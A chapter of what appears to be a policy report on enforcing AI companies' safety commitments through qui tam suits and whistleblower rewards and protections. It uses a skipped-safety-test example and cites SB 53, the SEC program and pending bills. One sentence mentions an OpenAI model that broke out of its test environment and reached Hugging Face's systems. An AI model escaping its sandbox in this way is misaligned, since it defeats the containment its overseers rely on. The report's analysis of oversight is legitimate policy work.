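A person who has not been injured can sometimes sue in federal court over an injury to the government. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name and keeps a share of what the defendant pays. The main American law that allows this is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud that costs the federal government money. Congress passed it in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union army. Judge Don Willett wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) that the Act "deputizes private citizens", but that the government retains the right to control the claims.

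### How a qui tam suit works

The relator files her complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it secret, even from the defendant. She also gives the government her evidence. The seal lasts 60 days, but judges can extend it for good cause, sometimes for years in complicated cases. Meanwhile, the Justice Department investigates and can demand documents and testimony from the company.

The department then either takes over the case, which lawyers call intervening, or declines. If it declines, the relator can continue the case with her own lawyers and at her own risk. The department can still intervene later if it has a good reason, and it can ask the judge to end the case.

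A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, recently about $14,000 to $29,000. The relator gets 15% to 25% of the money if the government took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it declined. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees.

The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that a relator has standing because Congress has in effect transferred to the relator part of the government's claim for damages. The owner of a legal claim can transfer it to someone else, who may then sue over the original owner's loss, as companies that buy unpaid debts do. Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency, had accused it of exaggerating the hours its staff worked on federally funded projects, which would not have harmed him personally. The Court said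 the possible reward wasn't enough to give him standing, since someone who bets on a trial also has a stake in the result but can't sue because of it. Stevens still lost, because the Act doesn't let private people sue a state.

### What the suits bring in

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* cover every fiscal year since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986. Fiscal years end in September.

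| | 2024 | 2025 | Total since October 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 980 | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments where the government pursued the case | $2.32 billion | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Settlements and judgments where it declined | $0.31 billion | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Relators' awards | $479 million | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

The number of suits and the total value of settlements and judgments both set records in fiscal year 2025. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a total of more than $6.8 billion, including cases the government started itself. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports more than $1.8 billion in settlements and judgments for the first half of 2026.

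Up to 2024, only about 10% of the money from qui tam suits came from cases the government had declined. That share rose to 43% in 2025, but the increase probably won't last. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion of the year's total came from three health care verdicts that are still on appeal. Relators get paid only when the defendant pays, which helps explain why their awards fell in a year of record recoveries.

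A relator probably benefits from the government's investigators, but the figures exaggerate how much difference the government's help makes to what she wins, because the government also picks the strongest cases.

### False assurances about AI

The Act applies to an AI company that knowingly makes a false statement to get or keep federal money. Recklessly ignoring the truth counts as knowing. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) says that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Some of the false statements will be about what a product can do. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026), for example, concerns a company's supposed ability to predict global events.

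A company can also break the law by leaving something out. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, had a bad reaction to medication prescribed by a mental health clinic and later died of a seizure. Her parents learned that many of the staff who treated her lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, as if qualified staff had provided the treatment. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it describes a service but omits that the provider broke an important rule.

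The broken rule has to be material, meaning it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The justices called this a demanding standard. Courts look at how agencies behave. If an agency usually refuses to pay contractors who break the rule, the rule is probably material. If the agency knows about the breach and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the rule isn't material. Labelling a rule a condition of payment in the contract is not enough to make it material.

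The nearest precedents for a broken safety commitment are settlements over cybersecurity. LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics contractor for the Navy, agreed to pay $507,144 for knowingly failing to meet the security requirements in its contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The company had given itself a perfect score of 110 on a required self-assessment. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that a 2024 audit by a Defense Department assessment center found the real score was negative. This is fairly similar to an AI company telling an agency that its model passed a test that nobody ran.

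Larger contractors have settled too. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026), and the aerospace contractor ILC settled for $13 million without admitting liability (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026). In these cases the government doesn't have to show that hackers stole anything, because its complaint is that it paid for security it didn't get. But most of the sums are small. A Justice Department official counted $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in a year (McLean, *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*, 2026), an average of about $5.8 million, compared with the $50 million that the company in the skipped-test example saved.

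Individual relators can still receive large sums. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misleading the government about its cybersecurity. The government declined to take over the case, and he pursued it alone. In 2022 the company settled for $9 million, of which he received $2.61 million.

The government has also used the Act against an AI company, though not over safety. Vimaan, which makes AI systems for warehouses, paid $1.5 million to settle allegations about a research grant for small businesses, according to the Justice Department's *San Jose AI Solutions Company Agrees To Pay $1.5 Million*. The government alleged that Vimaan certified its eligibility in 14 payment requests even though venture capital firms had acquired a majority of the company, which made it ineligible. Most of these cases ended in settlements,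 so they show what the government is willing to allege and what companies are willing to pay, but not how a court would rule.

### The skipped test in a $200 million contract

Suppose the company in the skipped-test example has a two-year federal contract worth $200 million. The contract requires an outside test, and the company bills the agency every month without mentioning that it skipped the test. An employee finds out and files a qui tam suit.

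If a court treated the whole $200 million as the government's loss, the company would owe $600 million. The employee would get $90 million to $150 million if the government took over the case, and $150 million to $180 million if it declined. At a 10% chance of being caught, the company's expected cost would be $60 million, so it would do better to run the test. This is the only American law discussed so far whose financial penalty could deter the company at those odds without a long list of violations or a large class of plaintiffs.

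A court might well find a much smaller loss, though. Courts usually measure the loss as the difference between what the government paid for and what it received, and here it received a working model. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out damages against SAIC, a contractor that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while concealing conflicts of interest, because the trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of SAIC's work. Courts have been tougher when the government got nothing tangible. In 2009 another appeals court counted the full value of small-business research grants that a company had won by lying, because the government's only purpose had been to support companies that deserved the grants.

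The skipped test looks more like the SAIC case. The government could argue that an untested model is worthless for sensitive work, but that would be hard to defend if the agency had used the model for two years and was satisfied with it. If the court decided that the missing test made the contract worth $5 million less, the company would owe $15 million, plus penalties. If the court found no loss, the company would owe roughly $340,000 to $690,000 in penalties for 24 false invoices. If the company had a 10% chance of being caught, the court would have to put the loss at about $167 million, or 83% of the contract, to deter it.

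The employee could also lose the case on materiality. If the agency learned of the skipped test and kept paying because it wanted the newest model, those continued payments would be the company's best defense.

### What the Act leaves out

Most safety commitments have nothing to do with federal money. If the company had made its promise only on its website and had no government customers, no one could sue it under the Act. If criminals then used the untested model to empty a thousand bank accounts, there would be no damages to triple, because the government would have lost nothing.

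The False Claims Act also doesn't cover some promises made directly to the government. An AI company that gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to its models isn't asking for payment, so lying to the center wouldn't be a false claim, though it might be a crime. Many states have their own versions of the Act, but these also generally protect only public money.

### A qui tam law for safety commitments

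To cover these promises, a legislature would first have to turn them into a duty to the government. SB 53 already does this in California, but only the attorney general can collect the penalty. The legislature could also let a relator sue for the penalty and keep part of it. It would also have to raise the penalty, because a share of the current $1 million maximum wouldn't cover the cost of a suit.

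The penalty should be a fixed sum, or a multiple of what the company saved, because there is usually no public loss to measure. It might not have to be $500 million. If paying insiders raised the chance of catching the company from 10% to 30%, a penalty of $200 million would cost it $60 million on average, which is more than it saved. The relator wouldn't need 30% of the penalty either. Suppose the suit cost her $2 million and she lost $5 million in future earnings because the industry stopped hiring her. With a 50% chance of winning, an 8% share would be worth $8 million, which covers both.

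*Stevens* didn't fully settle whether a private person would have standing to sue under a federal law of this kind. The justices noted that fraud injures the government in two ways, by taking its money and by breaking its laws. A company that skipped a test would usually only break the law. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a patent lawyer named Raymond Stauffer sued over bow ties marked with the numbers of expired patents, using an old law that let anyone sue over false patent markings for half the penalty. A federal appeals court held that the violation of the law was enough to give him standing, although the markings had cost the government no money. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the point.

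The patent law also shows why careful drafting matters. Another ruling had allowed a penalty of up to $500 for each falsely marked article, so a careless manufacturer of cheap plastic cups could in theory owe billions of dollars. People filed hundreds of suits, often over patents that had expired, and in 2011 Congress took away the public's right to sue. An AI law could avoid this by counting one violation for each untested model, regardless of the number of users, and by excluding trivial breaches.

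The law would need some other changes from the False Claims Act. A 60-day seal would last about as long as the missing test would take, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The law could instead require the government to decide within two weeks whether to ask a judge to delay the release or order the test. Leaving that request to the government would be safer, since *Stevens* was about a claim for money. The relator should still get a minimum award if her information led to the order, because otherwise she would earn more by waiting to sue until after the release.

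### The constitutional challenge

Under the U.S. Constitution, the president appoints the "Officers of the United States", but nobody appoints relators. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies in Florida of using false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. The government declined to take over the case. Five years later a federal judge dismissed it, ruling that a relator is an officer whom the president hasn't appointed. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, this was the only decision to hold the Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

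The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that an officer must have a continuing position, and compared relators to a surgeon whom the government paid per examination to check pension applicants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that the surgeon wasn't an officer. A relator likewise works on one case, earns nothing unless it succeeds, and can't pass the role to a successor.

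Relators can keep suing for now, but the court didn't decide whether they exercise too much government power. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider two other arguments: that qui tam suits give private people executive power that belongs to the president, and that they keep the president from taking care "that the laws be faithfully executed". The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, though one of those cases has gone to mediation. In 2023 three Supreme Court justices said there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, but in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take up the question, as Dinsmore reports.

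The best argument that these suits are constitutional is historical. England had used them for centuries, and the first U.S. Congress, which included several people who had helped write the Constitution, passed a number of laws that relied on them. One let an informer sue over a missing census return and keep half the fine. Those lawmakers are unlikely to have thought such suits unconstitutional. The Justice Department relied partly on this history in Boynton, Handberg and colleagues' *Brief for Appellant United States of America* (2025), filed under President Biden, and has continued to defend the Act under President Trump.

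The trial judge in *Zafirov* wasn't persuaded by the history, and an early Congress can make mistakes. At the appeal hearing, Judge Robert Luck pressed both sides on whether they could rely on such old laws, according to the National Law Review. But if the historical argument is sound, it should apply at least as well to AI. A fixed penalty for a missing test report, shared with the person who reported the violation, is closer to the census law than triple damages for Medicare fraud are.

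A state could avoid most of this uncertainty by passing its own qui tam law and having its own courts hear the cases. The clauses at issue in *Zafirov* apply to the federal government, and state courts aren't bound by the federal injury requirement.

### Weak suits, delay and dismissal

Rewards can attract bad cases as well as good ones. Qui tam filings rose by 82% between 2023 and 2025. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* attributes a surge in new complaints to people using AI to search public data for possible fraud, and reports that experts worry more companies will face false allegations. Some of these suits will have merit, but it is too early to know how many. Even a baseless suit takes up the government's time and may cost the company a lot in legal fees.

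The False Claims Act blocks many suits based on information that is already public, unless the person suing is an original source of it. A similar rule in an AI law would favor employees over outsiders who search public information. It might also shut out watchdogs like the Midas Project, which based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a comparison of OpenAI's published documents. A legislature could exempt suits that the attorney general approves.

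A relator may also have a reason to wait. In the $200 million contract, the company bills about $8.3 million a month. If a court counted every payment as a loss, an employee who sued after one month could expect 15% of $25 million, or $3.75 million. After two years, her share would be $90 million. The Act discourages waiting because generally only the first person to file over a particular fraud can go ahead, so an employee who waits may lose her share to a colleague. This incentive is much weaker if she is the only one who knows about the skipped test than if many people do. A fixed penalty would mostly solve the problem, because it wouldn't grow with each invoice. The law could also reduce the award of anyone who knew about a missing test and let the release go ahead without reporting it.

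The government's power to dismiss suits is harder to deal with. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors, and then the Food and Drug Administration, that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Ventavia fired her the same day she contacted the agency. She filed a qui tam suit in January 2021, alleging that the government had bought the vaccine based on manipulated data. The Justice Department first declined to take over the case and later stepped in to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, in an opinion by Judge Willett. Her separate claim that Ventavia illegally retaliated against her also failed.

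The government may well have been right about Jackson's claims, but an employee who reported a skipped AI test could be in much the same position if the government badly wanted the model. The Eleventh Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, noted that judges must let the government dismiss a qui tam suit "in all but the most exceptional cases". Taking this power away would make the law easier to challenge in court, since one of the main arguments that qui tam suits are constitutional is that the government stays in control of them. It would be better to let the government dismiss a suit over a skipped test only after publishing its reasons and saying whether it believes the test took place.

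## Whistleblower rewards and protection

An employee who finds out about the skipped test can tell a government agency and leave the legal work to its lawyers, instead of suing anyone herself. The law can help her in three ways. Protection from retaliation makes it illegal for her employer to punish her for reporting. A reporting channel, such as a hotline or a secure website, gives her somewhere to send what she knows. A whistleblower reward pays her a share of any penalty that an agency collects because of her information.

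A whistleblower law can provide reporting channels, protection from retaliation, or rewards, and it can provide one without the others. An anonymous hotline is little help to an employee whose manager guesses that she used it. Protection usually applies only after the employer has retaliated, and at best it leaves her as well off as she was before. Only a reward can leave her better off for reporting. California's and the EU's AI laws provide channels and protection but no rewards.

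### How the SEC pays for tips

The best-known American reward program belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis.

An employee or outsider who suspects a violation of securities law can send the SEC a tip, anonymously if a lawyer submits it. The SEC's staff decide whether to investigate. If they bring a case that ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and the whistleblower can apply for an award. To qualify, she must have voluntarily provided original information that led to the case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC then pays her 10% to 30% of the money collected, from a fund financed by violators' payments.

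The SEC pays a higher percentage to people whose information was especially important, who gave its staff a lot of help, or who used their company's own reporting system. It pays less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

Insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using accounting tricks to trade with customers' money. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and in 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). Other whistleblowers get nothing even after the SEC approves their claims. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had saved its staff a great deal of time, but paid nothing because it had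 collected no money in that case.

Awards have fallen a long way since 2023, when one person received a record $279 million.

| Fiscal year (ending in September) | People who received awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

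The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), which describes the agency as stingier than it used to be but still supportive of the program. The average award is larger than the typical one because a few people receive most of the money. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) found that three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded by early August, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Most applicants get nothing. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the SEC granted about 16% of the claims it decided in 2025, down from about 35% the year before.

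The SEC's whistleblower program covers only violations of securities law, but breaking a safety commitment might sometimes be one. If the company in the skipped-test example had told investors that an outside laboratory tests every model, and the claim mattered to them, the employee could report a possible securities fraud. Such a report is probably the best chance of a reward that an insider at an AI company has today when no federal contract is involved. An SB 53 penalty wouldn't qualify. Even if the SEC's rules applied to it, they require more than $1 million, and the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million.

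### Why a tip doesn't force anyone to act

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026 (SEC, 2026), and many of those didn't start with a tip. Most tips therefore lead to no result that the sender will ever see. If the SEC doesn't act, a whistleblower can't bring the case on its behalf, whereas a relator can continue a qui tam suit after the government declines to take it over.

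A tip gives an enforcer the information to bring a case, but not a reason to bring it. California's attorney general could still decide that a case with no victims and a $1 million maximum penalty wasn't worth his lawyers' time, even if the employee told him about the skipped test. Her report would make it somewhat harder for him to do nothing, because he could no longer say he hadn't known.

The effect on the company depends on both the number of witnesses and the attorney general. Suppose ten employees know about the skipped test and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is

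1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If the attorney general acts on half of such reports and always wins, the company has a 20% chance of paying a penalty, twice the 10% assumed so far. The penalty needed to deter it falls from $500 million to $250 million. If better protection or a reward doubled each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the required penalty would fall to about $150 million. Even then, under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the company would expect to pay only about $330,000 for a breach that saved it $50 million.

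### Who reports wrongdoing, and why

Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out what makes people come forward in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about it. They gave a range when the sources didn't settle a fact.

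At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and about 80% of those insiders were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, 27% had a financial one, and at least a third held a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside.

Organizations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers and unjustly fired 20% to 30%. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Four people received death threats. Common deterrents included fear of retaliation, social consequences, and doubt that anyone would act on the report, which affected at least 40% of the whistleblowers.

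Beri and Baker recommend offering rewards, although money motivated only about a quarter of the people they studied. They point out that only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the low figure is weak evidence of what a reward would do. The whistleblowers' moral motives don't show that rewards are unnecessary either, because the sample contains only people who spoke up and whose information had an effect. It leaves out employees who cared just as much but kept quiet to protect their savings, and a reward might persuade them to speak up.

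The sample also consists of famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. With 30 cases, each person accounts for more than three percentage points. The study helps describe the pressures on whistleblowers, but it can't show which policies would lead more people to blow the whistle.

### Evidence from finance and tax

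Better evidence on rewards comes from comparing people who could earn them with people who couldn't. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

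Rewards also seem to prevent some fraud. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by the SEC's program with companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws. They found that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. Grunewald also cites research suggesting that the program has deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments, which found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when they can earn a reward.

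The evidence from tax whistleblowing is mostly about revenue. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. In fiscal year 2024 it paid $123.5 million in awards on $474.7 million of collections. Insiders clearly have information that is valuable to the IRS, but we can't tell from these figures how much it would have found without them. Many awards also take around a decade, so an employee who has just lost her job can't count on one to cover her living expenses.

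These results probably apply only partly to AI. Fraud and tax evasion usually involve money that an agency can recover and share with the whistleblower. A skipped safety test may involve no such money, and the penalty may be tiny.

### What the AI laws protect

SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of many European laws, now including the AI Act.

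The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first US federal law written for insiders at AI companies. Congress hasn't passed it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

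| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others with a work connection | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of SB 53, and dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, and security flaws that could allow theft |
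| Where they can report | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal agencies, Congress, or managers |
| New channel | Anonymous channel inside each large developer | The AI Office's online tool | None |
| Main gaps | Contractors, outside testers and most other staff | People working outside Europe | Outside laboratories' staff and unpaid testers |
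| Reward | None | None | None |

SB 53 defines protected employees narrowly. An earlier draft would have covered contractors too, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, also criticizes the law for not expressly letting whistleblowers recover compensation for financial harm or emotional distress.

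An older law, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects nearly any employee who reports a violation of any law to the government or to a manager with authority to deal with it. Before SB 53, skipping a promised test often broke no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. SB 53 now requires the company to follow its own framework, so Section 1102.5 protects an accountant or salesperson who reports the skipped test, as well as safety staff. This may be one of SB 53's more useful effects, and it doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

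The federal bill might do less for the same employee, because it covers violations of federal law and the framework duty is in state law. She could argue that the company was deceiving customers, which federal law forbids, or that it had failed to respond to a danger. But without the test, she might not know whether the model was dangerous. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but recommend extending it to violations of state AI laws.

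The laboratory due to run the test would notice the cancellation immediately. Its staff don't work for the AI company, so SB 53 doesn't cover them. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill probably doesn't either, especially if the laboratory tests models under an unpaid partnership. The EU's rules are broader, but in practice they would do little to help an American laboratory if an American developer stopped sending it work.

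### Dangers that are legal

Laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking work badly for a new technology, because a company can do something very dangerous before anyone has banned it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might conclude that this was a crime, but an employee deciding whether to report it beforehand couldn't be sure the company had broken any law.

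SB 53 has since made some of this conduct illegal, but only where the risk is catastrophic. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems raises a similar problem. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

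The alternative is to protect anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a substantial and specific danger, whether or not it is illegal. Federal government employees have had this protection for decades, and Illinois gives it to employees generally. The main drawback is that employees and companies may disagree in good faith about what is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act tries to address this by covering only a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could point to any minor step it had taken. They are probably right that the extra condition does more harm than good. An employee who reports a real danger that the company is already handling does little damage, since the agency can ask the company what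 it has done.

Rewards paid out of a company's penalties can't help when its conduct is dangerous but legal, because there is no penalty to share with the employee. In these cases, the law can only protect employees and give them a channel to someone who can act, unless it pays for useful information from public funds.

### What an insider stands to lose

AI companies pay many of their employees largely in shares, so employees who speak up can lose an unusual amount of money. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, gradually over several years, and employees who leave lose any that haven't vested. Even vested shares may be at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise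 the company, although refusing could have cost him nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Suppose the employee in the skipped-test example has $5 million in unvested shares and a 60% chance of losing them if she reports. Her expected loss is $3 million. If SB 53 paid rewards at the SEC's rates, her reward from the maximum $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. If the state had a 50% chance of winning and collecting that penalty, her expected reward would be $50,000 to $150,000.

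Under the earlier condition for an enforcer, the employee reports only if B, the value she places on doing the right thing, is at least $2.85 million. Many of the people in Beri and Baker's sample evidently value it highly. But a law that works only if employees give up $3 million each will not get reports from most of the people who know about a breach. The reward alone would persuade her only if the penalty were at least $20 million with a 30% share, or $60 million with a 10% share.

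Better protection could achieve as much as a larger reward. If it cut her chance of losing the shares from 60% to 20%, her expected loss would fall to $1 million, and a 30% share of a penalty of about $6.7 million would cover it. The federal bill offers double back pay to employees who prove retaliation, but neither the bill nor the courts have settled whether that includes unvested shares. If her salary is $300,000 and she is out of work for a year, double back pay comes to $600,000, about an eighth of the $5 million she might have lost. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the bill explicitly cover equity. They also recommend presuming retaliation if the company punishes an employee within 90 days of her report, and protecting foreign employees whose visas depend on their jobs.

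Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because few employees know they are unenforceable. The SEC bans agreements that impede people from contacting it, and it can fine a company for writing one even if nobody tried to report anything. In fiscal year 2024 it collected $18 million in one such case. The federal AI bill would make these agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but wouldn't punish a company for using them, so a company would lose little by continuing to use them.

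### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The closest proposal to a whistleblower reward program for AI is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which deals with chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the rules, is short of staff. In mid-2025, according to Grunewald, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The act would pay people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, protect them from retaliation and keep their identities confidential.

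The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, according to *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (Fang, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version 43–1 in April, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June the House sponsor, Thomas Kean, offered the text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, apparently the House's version of the annual defense bill. Negotiators were still working on the defense bill in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The whistleblower bill doesn't appear to have become law yet.

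Chip smuggling suits a reward program better than skipped tests do, because the penalty can be up to twice the value of the illegal transaction. Someone who reported a $100 million shipment could in theory receive $20 million to $60 million. If a safety law set the penalty at twice what the company saved, the company in the skipped-test example would owe $100 million, and the employee could receive $10 million to $30 million. Even with a 50% chance of success, her expected reward would exceed her $3 million expected loss. But a $100 million penalty would deter the company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 50%.

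The bill would pay for awards, staff and publicity from a fund of collected penalties. Grunewald thinks the program could start before it has any money, because the agency has collected a median of about $13 million a year in penalties since 1996. A program for safety commitments would be harder to start, since nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. It would need other funding, perhaps fees on large developers like those New York charges to run its AI safety office.

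### Minimum awards and compensation funds

If legislators won't raise the penalty, they could guarantee whistleblowers a minimum award. To cover an expected loss of $3 million with a 50% chance of success, the award would have to be $6 million, six times SB 53's maximum penalty. Beri and Baker warn against paying more than the penalty, because a company and an employee could then collude. The company could skip a test on purpose, pay the $1 million, and split the remaining $5 million with the employee who reported it.

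A fund that compensates whistleblowers for proven losses would be safer, provided that it recovers the money from the employer that retaliated. It could pay an employee's salary and legal bills while her case was pending, so that she wouldn't have to wait for an investigation to end. It could also help someone who reported a danger that broke no law, or whose report led the company to run the test before release. Neither would receive anything from a reward based on a percentage of the penalty, because there would be no penalty.

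Compensation alone leaves the employee no better off than if she had kept quiet. Adding a modest reward, perhaps 5% of a $100 million penalty, would give her a reason to report without making the award larger than the penalty.

### False reports, trade secrets and internal reporting

One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If agencies penalised innocent companies often enough, companies would have less reason to obey the law. The SEC requires whistleblowers to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true. It can also ban people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, as it did to five claimants in fiscal year 2025. The SEC still has to sort the tips, and critics say its whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 employees, is badly understaffed.

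An agency can fairly easily check a claim that a company skipped a test, because it can ask for the laboratory's report. Judging a claim that a model is dangerous takes much more expertise, so an agency that rewarded both kinds of claim would need technical staff who could tell a serious warning from a disagreement between colleagues.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A law that protected every disclosure about an AI model would let an employee give valuable research to a competitor and claim whistleblower protection. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals reproduce it. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. LawAI notes that this doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. A new law could cover those reports too, while still requiring the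 whistleblower to use a secure government channel. The worry about trade secrets carries little weight in the skipped-test example, because the employee needs to reveal only that the company promised a test and never ran it.

The most serious objection may be that rewards discourage internal reporting. An employee who could earn millions from an agency has less reason to tell her manager, who might fix the problem the same day. The SEC's program tries to prevent this by paying more to people who report internally. They can also receive an award if the company investigates their complaint and then reports the violation to the SEC. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organizations, though few of them could have earned a reward by reporting elsewhere.

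In the skipped-test example, reporting internally makes sense if the employee thinks someone forgot to run the test. If executives cancelled it to save $50 million, she would be reporting to the people who made that decision, and they would know to watch her. The law should therefore encourage internal reports without requiring them, and let employees go straight to the agency when a release is days away.

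## Bug bounties and outside testers

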